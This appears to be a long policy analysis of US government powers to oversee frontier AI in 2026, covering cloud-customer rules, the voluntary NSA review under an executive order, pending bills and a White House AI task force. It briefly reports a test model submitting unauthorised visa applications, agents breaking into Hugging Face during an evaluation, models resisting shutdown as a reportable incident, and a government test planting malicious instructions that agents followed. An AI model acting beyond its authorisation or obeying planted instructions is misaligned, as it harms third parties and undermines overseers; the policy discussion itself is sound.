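### Identifying cloud customers

Foreign hackers often rent American servers under false names, attack from them and disappear before investigators arrive. To make this harder, Trump ordered the department to require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. He did so in Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, using an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared under IEEPA. In Executive Order 14110, Biden ordered the department to make the same companies report foreigners who trained large AI models on their machines.

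The department combined both instructions in a proposed rule of 29 January 2024. It would have applied to infrastructure as a service, the part of the cloud business that rents out computing power on which customers run software of their own choosing. The cloud companies would have had several duties:

- They would have had to find out whether each customer was foreign and verify the identity of those who were. This included collecting names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses.
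- They would have had to make foreign resellers of their services carry out the same checks.
- They would have had to certify to the department every year that they were doing so, although a company with a good programme against abuse could have asked for an exemption from the identity checks.
- They would have had 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The department planned to define the technical threshold separately.

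The department could also have ordered cloud companies to refuse or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in countries where many attackers operated. That would have let it stop a foreign developer before its model existed.

Cloud companies could have produced the training reports most easily for very large customers. A cloud company may not see what its customers run, but it knows how many chips they rent and for how long. A customer with 5,000 H100s would need nearly four months at the theoretical maximum 8-bit speed to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the company could reasonably ask what such a large order was for. But if the customer split the training evenly between two cloud companies, neither would necessarily know that the total had passed a threshold.

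The rule would hardly have affected a chatbot's users. Someone who asks Fable 5 for a shift plan cannot install an operating system or run any program they choose on Anthropic's machines, so an ordinary chat service is not infrastructure as a service. An American developer's training run on rented American chips would not have required a report either, unless the developer was working for a foreign person. The rule would therefore not have given Commerce a basis for reviewing American model launches.

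The 2024 proposal would have been more useful against foreign developers that rent chips inside the United States, a case that the November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover. The department would at least have learned which foreign company was renting the chips and when it planned a large training run.

The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and the rule still appears to be only a proposal. The revocation removed the instruction to collect AI training reports but left Trump's own 2021 order in place, so the department could still pursue the identity checks and account restrictions. IEEPA also lets the President require reports about transactions he may regulate, which could support a new order on AI training. The informational-materials exemption would be less of an obstacle to regulating rented chips than to regulating a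 chatbot, because renting out a chip does not involve publishing information.

### What each power allows

The table shows what the department could do with each power over AI. The last column describes the January 2024 proposal as if it were final.

| | Defense Production Act surveys | Executive Order 13873 | Cloud-customer proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learn** | Training plans, clusters, security of weights and existing test results | Details of a transaction under investigation | Identities of foreign customers and reports of their large training runs |
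| **Block** | Nothing | Supply or use of risky technology from foreign adversaries | Cloud accounts of certain foreign customers |
| **Condition** | Only how and when companies report | Permission for a transaction, for example on changes to the product | Access to cloud accounts for certain foreign customers |
| **Effect on an American model's launch at home** | Can provide warning but cannot stop it | None, unless the model contains a foreign adversary's technology | None in ordinary cases |
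| **Position in December 2026** | Power runs to 11 December unless Congress extends it; the 2024 reporting rule was apparently never made final | Available, but apparently unused against Chinese AI models | Apparently never made final |

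## Government review of models before launch

No federal law in force in December 2026 requires an American developer to get the government's permission before it launches an AI model at home. Officials have instead used agreements, informal requests and a voluntary scheme that President Trump ordered in June. People call all of these "review", but the word covers four different things:

- testing, in which government experts or other outsiders examine what a model can do
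- notification, in which the developer tells the government something, such as that it has trained a large model or that a model has misbehaved
- permission, without which the developer may not launch
- conditions on use, which limit who may have the model.

A government can test a product without requiring permission to sell it. The US government crash-tests cars and publishes the results, but carmakers certify their own cars and can sell new ones without waiting for approval. A drug company has to wait for approval before it can sell a new drug. One way to recognise a permission requirement is that the company can't sell its product if officials never reply.

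### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. Most of it is about protecting government networks and critical infrastructure from hackers who use AI. Section 3, which deals with new models, gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

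The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies set a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify. Before deciding, the Director consults the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would fall outside the scheme.

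A developer that takes part goes through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
2. If the model does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to let "other trusted partners" use the model.
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

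The 30 days are counted back from the date partners get the model, not from its public launch. If a developer plans to supply partners on 1 October, the government could get the model as early as 1 September, and the developer could release it to everyone on 2 October. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still meet the order's terms. The order does not cover a developer that wants to release a model to the public without supplying partners first.

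Under the order, the government tests a model and helps choose its early users only if the developer agrees. Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 as a licensing power, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. A developer could not enforce section 3(c) in court, because the order creates no rights against the government. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic ten days after the order relied on ECRA, so it did not breach the order's wording, although it was hard to reconcile with a policy of voluntary cooperation.

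The Commerce Department has a small part in the review. The Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security lead the work on section 3 and must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the Director of NIST. Trump did not mention BIS or the Commerce testing centre in the order, and the Secretary is not among the officials whom the NSA Director consults before designating a model. Commerce, which restricted Fable and Mythos, therefore has no formal say in which models the government considers powerful enough to examine.

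The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it significant that an intelligence agency was chosen over a civilian body such as NIST. A practical argument for the choice is that the NSA employs people who know how real attacks work and who may see classified evidence about them. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark, and provides no new money.

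### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished. CBS News reported an official's confirmation in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also kept the testing metrics private.

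In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration still had not released the framework. The administration does not appear to have published a version since.

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret. If the NSA published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities worried the government. But developers mostly need to know about procedure, such as whom to contact, who will handle their model and what happens to any copies afterwards. A public framework could explain these procedures without revealing any of the tests.

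Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, because the criteria are classified. A company planning a June launch might learn in May that officials want 30 days with the model. Large developers can ask early and keep staff with security clearances, but a start-up may be unable to afford such staff.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already work with the agencies concerned and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Adding an assessor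 would take time in a process that lasts 30 days at most, but the assessor could check the benchmark before a model arrived for review.

### Choosing the trusted partners

Neither the order nor any published document sets out who can be a trusted partner. The order comes closest in its section on cyber defence, where Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered frontier models where appropriate.

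A bank that uses a powerful model a month before its competitors can find and repair weaknesses in its software before criminals have the same tool. A security company with early access can build a product on the model while its rivals wait. Ropes & Gray warns that selecting companies for early access could create a tiered market in which some regularly get the best models first.

The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing partners by their function. A small water company could then qualify because of the systems it protects, even if it had no existing relationship with a developer. The proposal would also give the Commerce Department a clearer role in the scheme. Published criteria would have helped in June, when Lutnick approved more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5 and outsiders could not tell why others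 were not included.

### Whether a developer can say no

In June 2026 OpenAI staged a launch at the government's request, giving some users access before others. In the scheme above, this was a condition on who may use a model. The framework did not exist yet, so OpenAI had no finished procedure to follow.

OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence that developers are free to refuse. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic that month and may have expected similar treatment if it refused, whatever officials told it. In July, Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that BIS had tools to limit models whose developers did not follow the path set out in the order.

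A developer can lawfully decline a voluntary review, but doing so is risky if it has foreign customers and staff. Refusal is not by itself evidence of the military-intelligence risk that section 744.22(b) requires, and it is doubtful whether access to a model is an export at all. However, a developer that kept the government out would have less evidence to offer officials worried about its safeguards. If those officials decided against it, it would have little chance of overturning their decision in court.

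Ropes & Gray expects companies to face further pressure to join if most large developers take part, because the review may then be seen as the normal standard of care and staying out could hurt a company's reputation.

BIS can still restrict a model that has gone through the review. If the unnamed person who spoke to Reuters is right, officials had approved Fable 5 before its launch, and that approval did not prevent the June order. Executive Order 14409 does not require BIS to accept the NSA's opinion of a model. The government could make the scheme more attractive by promising that BIS would not restrict a reviewed model without new evidence.

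On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. A day later, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the administration would require AI companies to report such incidents. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the President's new Super Intelligence Force described reporting as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

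This notification comes after something has gone wrong, so it gives the government no say over a launch. The government would also need a legal basis to compel a company that refuses. BIS could demand some of the same information through a compulsory survey, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

### The Commerce testing centre

The department has tested frontier models since before the NSA's benchmark existed. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, days after President Biden's executive order on AI, and placed it within NIST. Congress never passed a law establishing it.

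In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after launch. Later that year it and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined whether the models could help with tasks such as cyberattacks and biological research, and published their findings soon after each launch. The companies did not need the institute's approval to launch a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not require public disclosure of tests or cover every frontier developer.

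Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Dropping "safety" from the name reflected a shift in emphasis towards national security and American competitiveness. That September, the centre compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American models. In one set of tests, its researchers planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as those built on the American models.

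The department hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published that November. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

The centre also stopped publishing evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST adopted the term more widely. Its general web page about its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017, last modified 30 September 2026), now describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts".

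The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. For export enforcement alone, BIS asked Congress for thirty times the centre's budget. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, even though the centre might use them to find faults in OpenAI's models.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre, so the details remain uncertain. Some critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that closer ties to the President could bring the centre attention and money.

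Both effects are possible, but the critics' fear is harder to dismiss now that the centre has stopped publishing its results. Other researchers used to be able to compare those results with their own, but the public knows the centre's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic.

Developers are also hiring outside evaluators. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role this leaves for government testing. One answer is that a government laboratory can disclose findings a developer would prefer to keep quiet, but only if the centre publishes its results.

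### The American AI Security Act

A House bill introduced on 10 November 2026 would make review compulsory. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, the New York Republican behind the Remote Access Security Act. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes how the American AI Security Act would work:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
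2. Before launching such a model, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The developer must do the same before deploying a substantially modified version.
3. The NSA examines whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
4. The review takes up to 30 days, and the government may extend it by another 30.
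5. The developer can generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may launch anyway.

The bill combines notification and testing with a limited form of permission. A developer that submitted a model on 1 March would normally have an answer by 31 March, or by 30 April after an extension. If it heard nothing by then, it could launch the model. Large company mergers in the United States have a similar waiting period, but officials who want to block a merger must usually persuade a judge. Under the bill, the NSA's recommendations alone would hold up a launch.

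Although the NSA would judge the models, Commerce would have a much larger role than the consultation it has under Executive Order 14409. It would write the regulations, and could use them to decide which developers must take part and what counts as a substantial modification. If Commerce treated a new safeguard, such as the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5, as a substantial modification, a developer might have to wait up to 60 days to deploy it. The regulations would need an exception for urgent fixes.

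The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends.

### Other bills that give Commerce a role

The idea of putting a review office in the department is older than the dispute with Anthropic. A 2024 Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have created one for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it expired without becoming law.

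In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), developers would have to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and submit to audits by independent verification organisations, which Commerce would oversee. For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating AI models, but they could still regulate how people use them.

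The draft Great American AI Act would establish the Commerce testing centre in statute and have the Secretary appoint its director. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces this part to an older bipartisan bill. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. The centre's guidelines would remain voluntary. A statutory basis would make the centre harder for a future Secretary to rename or abolish, but not necessarily more independent, since the Secretary would choose its director.

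A related bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July. It also relies on licensed verification organisations and uses the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. A developer that used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to build a model and another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to improve it would therefore exceed the threshold, although neither stage would alone. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, lists the bill as H.R. 9925.

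Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a narrower law, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would require some developers to report to the Commerce Secretary. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Commerce would designate the models whose abilities pose significant risks. Their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, and Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

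Reportable incidents would include theft of a model's weights, attempts by a model to resist shutdown, and abilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. The definitions would matter a great deal in cases like Anthropic's visa applications. If a model fills in a public form without authorisation during testing, its developer should explain what happened, but the act does not clearly fall into any of these categories.

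| Proposal or scheme | Testing | Notification | Permission to launch | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, under a benchmark designed by the NSA and other agencies | Voluntary | None | The agencies in charge consult the Secretary, through NIST |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory, by the NSA | Compulsory before launch | Required, unless the government misses its deadline | Writes the regulations |
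| Great American AI Act draft | Audits by independent organisations, and evaluations by the Commerce testing centre | Published plans and reports of serious incidents | None | Oversees the auditors and houses the centre |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | None | Compulsory after incidents | None | Designates models and receives the reports |

Only Executive Order 14409 expressly provides for the government to help choose a model's early users. The NSA could perhaps recommend similar limits under the American AI Security Act. A separate House proposal from July would let the government act at any time. It would authorise officials to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

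### The case for and against compulsory review

Rep. Josh Gottheimer said on the day Trump signed the order that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). His concern is well founded, because a voluntary scheme is most likely to miss a developer that is in a hurry or has something to hide. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to join.

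Gottheimer also argues that private testing companies lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This is persuasive for some risks. An NSA analyst may know that a foreign intelligence service is looking for a particular kind of flaw and can check whether a model finds it, while an auditor without a clearance would not know to look. The argument is a weaker reason to exclude auditors altogether, because much of what can go wrong with a model involves no secrets.

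A statute could also treat developers more fairly than the June order did. It would apply to everyone whose model met the definition, give officials a deadline and tell companies in advance what they had to submit. Even a developer that dislikes government review may prefer a 60-day wait it can plan for to a letter that arrives on a Friday evening after launch. Anthropic called for a statutory process after it received Lutnick's letter.

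The usual objection to review before launch is that it delays releases. Trump's order begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and a wait of a month or two matters in an industry where a competitor may launch first. The bill reduces this problem by making all large American developers wait, but it could still put them at a disadvantage to Chinese developers, especially those that publish their weights. A separate bill from Gottheimer would keep Chinese models off government devices, but it would not stop private companies from using them.

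A harder problem is that the tests may not be good enough to base a decision on. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act. A test might check only whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss a serious mistake it made along the way. The public might take the NSA's approval as proof of safety when the agency had run out of time to find a fault. This is more likely if Congress doesn't fund enough testers, because the bill's default would let unexamined models through when there is a backlog.

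Critics can also object to the choice of the NSA. It gathers foreign intelligence partly by exploiting flaws in software, so it has its own use for a model that finds them. Three days after signing the executive order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the best models widely available to their staff. The NSA would be reviewing products it also wanted to use. Foreign customers may worry about what the NSA learns, and Ropes & Gray expects foreign developers to hesitate before giving their models to an American intelligence agency. The agency would also hold sensitive details about every leading model, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

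A permission requirement would face a free-speech challenge too, particularly if a developer wanted to publish its model's source code. The bill addresses some of the objections that defeated the encryption rules in *Bernstein* by setting a firm deadline and letting the developer proceed if officials miss it. The outcome might depend on how precisely Commerce defined the dangers that justify a recommendation and whether a developer could appeal it.

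The argument for requiring government permission before launch is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can switch them off after release if something goes wrong. A law could require permission before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model, and rely on testing and incident reports for models that stay on the developer's servers. The permission requirement would hinder open research, because independent scientists depend on downloading models to examine them.

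A review before launch would not have caught some of the worst incidents of 2026, because the models involved were still being tested. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Anthropic's visa applications also came from a model in testing. A developer can cause this sort of harm months before it plans to sell anything, when the bill would not yet give the NSA a model to examine. Rules on how developers secure their tests would address the danger more directly, and requiring them to report incidents within days would at least alert the government.

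## What it would mean for the Commerce Secretary to coordinate

Suppose an American developer reports that a thief has copied the weights of its newest model. Someone has to bring together the agencies that know about the thief, the model and the likely buyers, and give them a deadline for their advice. Someone has to call the company and remain its contact. If the NSA wants to watch the thief for another week and the Commerce Department wants to stop the company's exports at once, someone has to choose. If the company must stop doing something, an official with legal power has to sign the order.

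People call each of these jobs "coordination". The Commerce Secretary already has legal power to sign some binding orders, but he does the other four jobs for most frontier-model work only when the President wants him to.

### Where the Secretary's power comes from

The Commerce Secretary's power to sign binding orders comes from statute. In section 4813 of Title 50, part of ECRA, Congress told the Secretary to maintain the control list and require licences on the President's behalf, "in consultation with" the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The section does not require their consent, nor does it expressly require a separate consultation for every letter. This power covers only exports. The Secretary's authority to conduct compulsory industry surveys and ban foreign adversaries' technology rests on presidential orders, so a President could reassign it.

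The Secretary can invite other agencies to a meeting about frontier models, but no law requires them to attend. Even for emerging technologies under section 4817, Congress put the President in charge of the process. In Executive Order 14409, President Trump assigned the work on new models to the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security.

| Job | In export licensing | In the oversight of frontier models generally |
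|---|---|---|
| Convening agencies | Presidential order: the Secretary chairs the top board | Only if the President asks him to |
| Being the companies' contact | Statute and regulations: exporters apply to BIS | Voluntary agreements with the Commerce testing centre; other agencies have their own contacts |
| Setting the timetable | Presidential order sets the limits, and BIS starts the clock | No standing power |
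| Deciding disputes | Presidential order: Commerce officials decide first, then departments vote | No standing power |
| Signing binding orders | Statute | None over a launch at home |

In June, Lutnick did more than his legal powers required. He met Anthropic's co-founder and listed the company's commitments when he lifted the order. No statute made him the government's negotiator, so he could negotiate only as long as the President and the cabinet let him. The November rule on remote access to chips shows how a Secretary can lose that influence. BIS issued the rule under its own powers but said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

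If Trump ordered the Secretary to coordinate all oversight of frontier models, the other departments would have to attend the Secretary's meetings and answer his requests. Trump could also give him the NSA Director's job of deciding which models count as covered frontier models, because an executive order assigns that job. But only Congress could give the Secretary a power that no law grants to the executive branch, such as a general power to license domestic model launches.

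### How export licensing settles disagreements

Export licensing already has a procedure for settling disagreements between departments. President Clinton set it up in Executive Order 12981 of December 1995, and BIS put the details in Part 750 of the EAR. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any licence application sent to Commerce.

Suppose BIS has restricted a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Its American developer wants to let a bank in Madrid use it to check the bank's payment systems. If access counts as an export, the developer applies to BIS, and the case could run as follows:

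1. By day 9, BIS checks that the application is complete and refers it to the other departments.
2. By day 39, the departments make their recommendations. BIS treats silence as no objection. State recommends approval and Energy has no objection, but Defense recommends refusal because the bank's software contractor has engineers in China.
3. By day 53, the chair of the Operating Committee decides. The Commerce Secretary appoints the chair, who hears the departments but does not have to follow the majority. The chair approves the licence on condition that the contractor gets no access.
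4. By day 58, Defense must accept this or appeal. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, has to make the appeal in writing.
5. By day 69, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy decides by majority vote. A Commerce assistant secretary chairs it.
6. By day 74, the Secretary of Defense must decide whether to appeal again.
7. By day 85, the Export Administration Review Board votes. Its voting members are the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Commerce Secretary is in the chair.
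8. By day 90, a department head who lost the vote can appeal to the President, whose own decision has no deadline.

A case that goes to the highest level of review has a 90-day limit, but most applications never reach the committees. The 90 days do not include, for example, the time American officials take to visit the bank and check who would use the model, or the time Spain's government takes to give assurances.

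Commerce has an advantage at the lower levels because its officials chair both committees, and any department that disagrees must find a senior official willing to appeal. But at the top board, the Secretary has one of four votes and cannot overrule the other three departments. If BIS intends to refuse the licence, it must give the bank's developer its reasons and 20 days to reply.

The Secretary can skip all this by sending an is-informed letter. Suppose the bank is already using the model when the Secretary signs a letter requiring a licence for every foreign customer. The bank could lose access that evening. State might object that Spain is an ally, but it would have no committee to appeal to, because letters need no interagency review. The 90-day clock would start only if the developer then applied for a licence.

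The other departments also cannot formally appeal under the 1995 order when the Secretary withdraws a letter, because the order deals with licence applications. If the Pentagon had thought it too early to restore Anthropic's partners' access to Mythos 5 in June, it could still have complained to the White House.

The President could fix this without Congress by amending the order so that every letter restricting a model goes to the Operating Committee within nine days of BIS sending it, with the usual appeals. Commerce could still act the same evening, but it would soon have to defend the decision to departments that know about the threat or the country affected.

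### The Super Intelligence Force

Since October 2026, the main coordinating body has been in the White House. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose task is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the United States ahead in AI. According to RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), which reproduces his post, the force will also handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

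Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. It also divided up the work at that meeting. The table combines several press accounts of its members and their roles.

| Person | Position | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair; also leads work on the September accord with AI companies |
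| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Vice chair; law enforcement and responsibility |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair; critical infrastructure |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Vice chair; incident reporting and response |
| JD Vance | Vice President | Member |
| Pete Hegseth | Secretary of Defense | Member |
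| Scott Bessent | Secretary of the Treasury | Member |
| David Sacks | Former White House AI adviser | External participant; leads a study of AI risks |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former Secretary of State | External participant |

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross will run the working group on the accord with Clayton, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

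The Commerce Secretary holds none of the leading posts. It is unclear whether he has an ordinary seat, because the White House released little about the force and the early reports name different people. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vance and Bessent. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vance and Hegseth, along with the two external participants. Neither list claims to be complete, but neither includes Lutnick or anyone else from Commerce.

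The Hindustan Times also names the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) among the agencies the force will work with, but does not mention Commerce. Commerce therefore probably had no formal seat in October, though an unpublished charter could give it one. No announcement appears to have added the department by December.

The Commerce Secretary was also not among the 15 officials who were sent Trump's June memorandum on AI in the national security agencies, though the Treasury Secretary and the head of the personnel office were (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the memorandum calls for "deep, proactive" partnerships between the AI industry and agencies such as the FBI and Clayton's office. Developers therefore had several official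 contacts in Washington even before the force existed.

### What the force can make companies do

Michael's committee will develop ways for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If it succeeds, a developer whose weights had been stolen would probably report the theft first to a system that a Pentagon official designed. The force's leaders have warned that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", Stan reports.

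They did not explain how they would punish a company that ignored them. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton expects the FTC or the Justice Department to deal with wrongdoing. He did not mention BIS, although BIS's powers are the only ones the government has used to get a frontier model taken off the market.

Clayton has nevertheless given Anthropic instructions. After the company's test model submitted visa applications to the State Department, he said, "We immediately told Anthropic, you need to get in there" and help those affected. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) also quotes him as saying companies are responsible for what their products do.

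A company may well obey such an instruction, especially one from an official who reports to the President. But Congress created Clayton's office to lead the intelligence agencies, not to regulate private businesses. If Anthropic had refused, he would have had to ask another agency to find a law the company had broken.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained, "We still do not know what authority this new role will have." MeriTalk reports that he also asked whether the job would include setting safety standards or reviewing advanced models. The AI task force did not settle these questions at its first meeting. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the members discussed no new laws or rules and asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study AI's risks.

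Even the duty to report incidents looks unsettled. On 9 October the administration described reporting as an obligation, but the charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require it. That suggests the force's leaders announced the duty before working out its legal basis.

Reports also differ on whether the force will last 120 days or has 120 days to make its recommendations. Counted from the first meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027. If the force is due to close then, the President will have to extend it or assign its work elsewhere, and Commerce could ask for some of that work.

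The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will organise the department's criminal and civil cases and serve as its main contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. This affects Commerce because BIS can investigate an export crime but only the Justice Department can prosecute it. If a developer wilfully ignored an order from the Commerce Secretary, the Justice Department, not the Secretary, would decide whether to bring criminal charges.

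### Selling and restricting the same models

The Commerce Secretary also has to promote American AI abroad. In Executive Order 14320 of July 2025, Trump told him to create the American AI Exports Program, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's science adviser. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers. A package includes chips and data centres, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming.

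The Secretary chooses the packages after consulting State, Defense, Energy and the science adviser. Chosen packages get priority for government support, which can include loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help. The companies must still follow BIS's rules, including any requirement for an export licence. In October 2025, the department's International Trade Administration began asking industry how the programme should work.

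Suppose the Secretary chooses a package for Kenya's health service, built around an American developer's model. A year later, researchers find that attackers can get the same model to write working exploits. BIS might want to restrict access abroad while the developer fixes the problem. But the Secretary would be cutting off a service he had urged Kenya to buy, perhaps with American loans, so he would have a strong reason to question how serious the flaw was.

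A conflict could also affect developers outside the programme. If BIS restricted one company's model while the department was promoting a competitor's, the company and foreign buyers would wonder whether security was the only reason, and a BIS official who had decided honestly could still have trouble proving it.

The best argument for keeping both jobs in one department is that someone has to weigh them against each other anyway. Under ECRA, the government is supposed to protect security without needlessly damaging American competitiveness. An agency that only restricted exports might ignore the risk of pushing Kenya towards a Chinese model, which American officials could not inspect or switch off. The exports programme could also help with security if the Secretary made good safeguards a condition of support. Buyers would then know the terms before they signed, unlike Anthropic's foreign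 customers in June.

The department has not always put promoting industry ahead of regulating it. Lutnick restricted the most capable product of a leading American company, at a high cost to its business. But the government has also made chip exports to China conditional on receiving a share of the revenue, and critics accuse the department of protecting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Separate under secretaries handle promotion and regulation, but that separation protects BIS only as long as the Secretary respects it.

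One safeguard would be to require the Secretary to send any decision about a model in a promoted package to the Export Administration Review Board. He would still chair the board, but State, Defense and Energy could outvote him.

### What BIS has the capacity to do

BIS has several hundred employees and handles tens of thousands of licence applications a year. It is seeking $301 million for enforcement alone, according to S&P Global. Congress gave the entire bureau $191 million in fiscal 2024.

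More agents and investigators would help BIS find smuggled chips. They would be less help in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to export to a bank in Madrid, which is the job of the much smaller testing centre. With today's staff, a Secretary who coordinated the oversight of frontier models would have more money for enforcing decisions than for checking whether those decisions were right.

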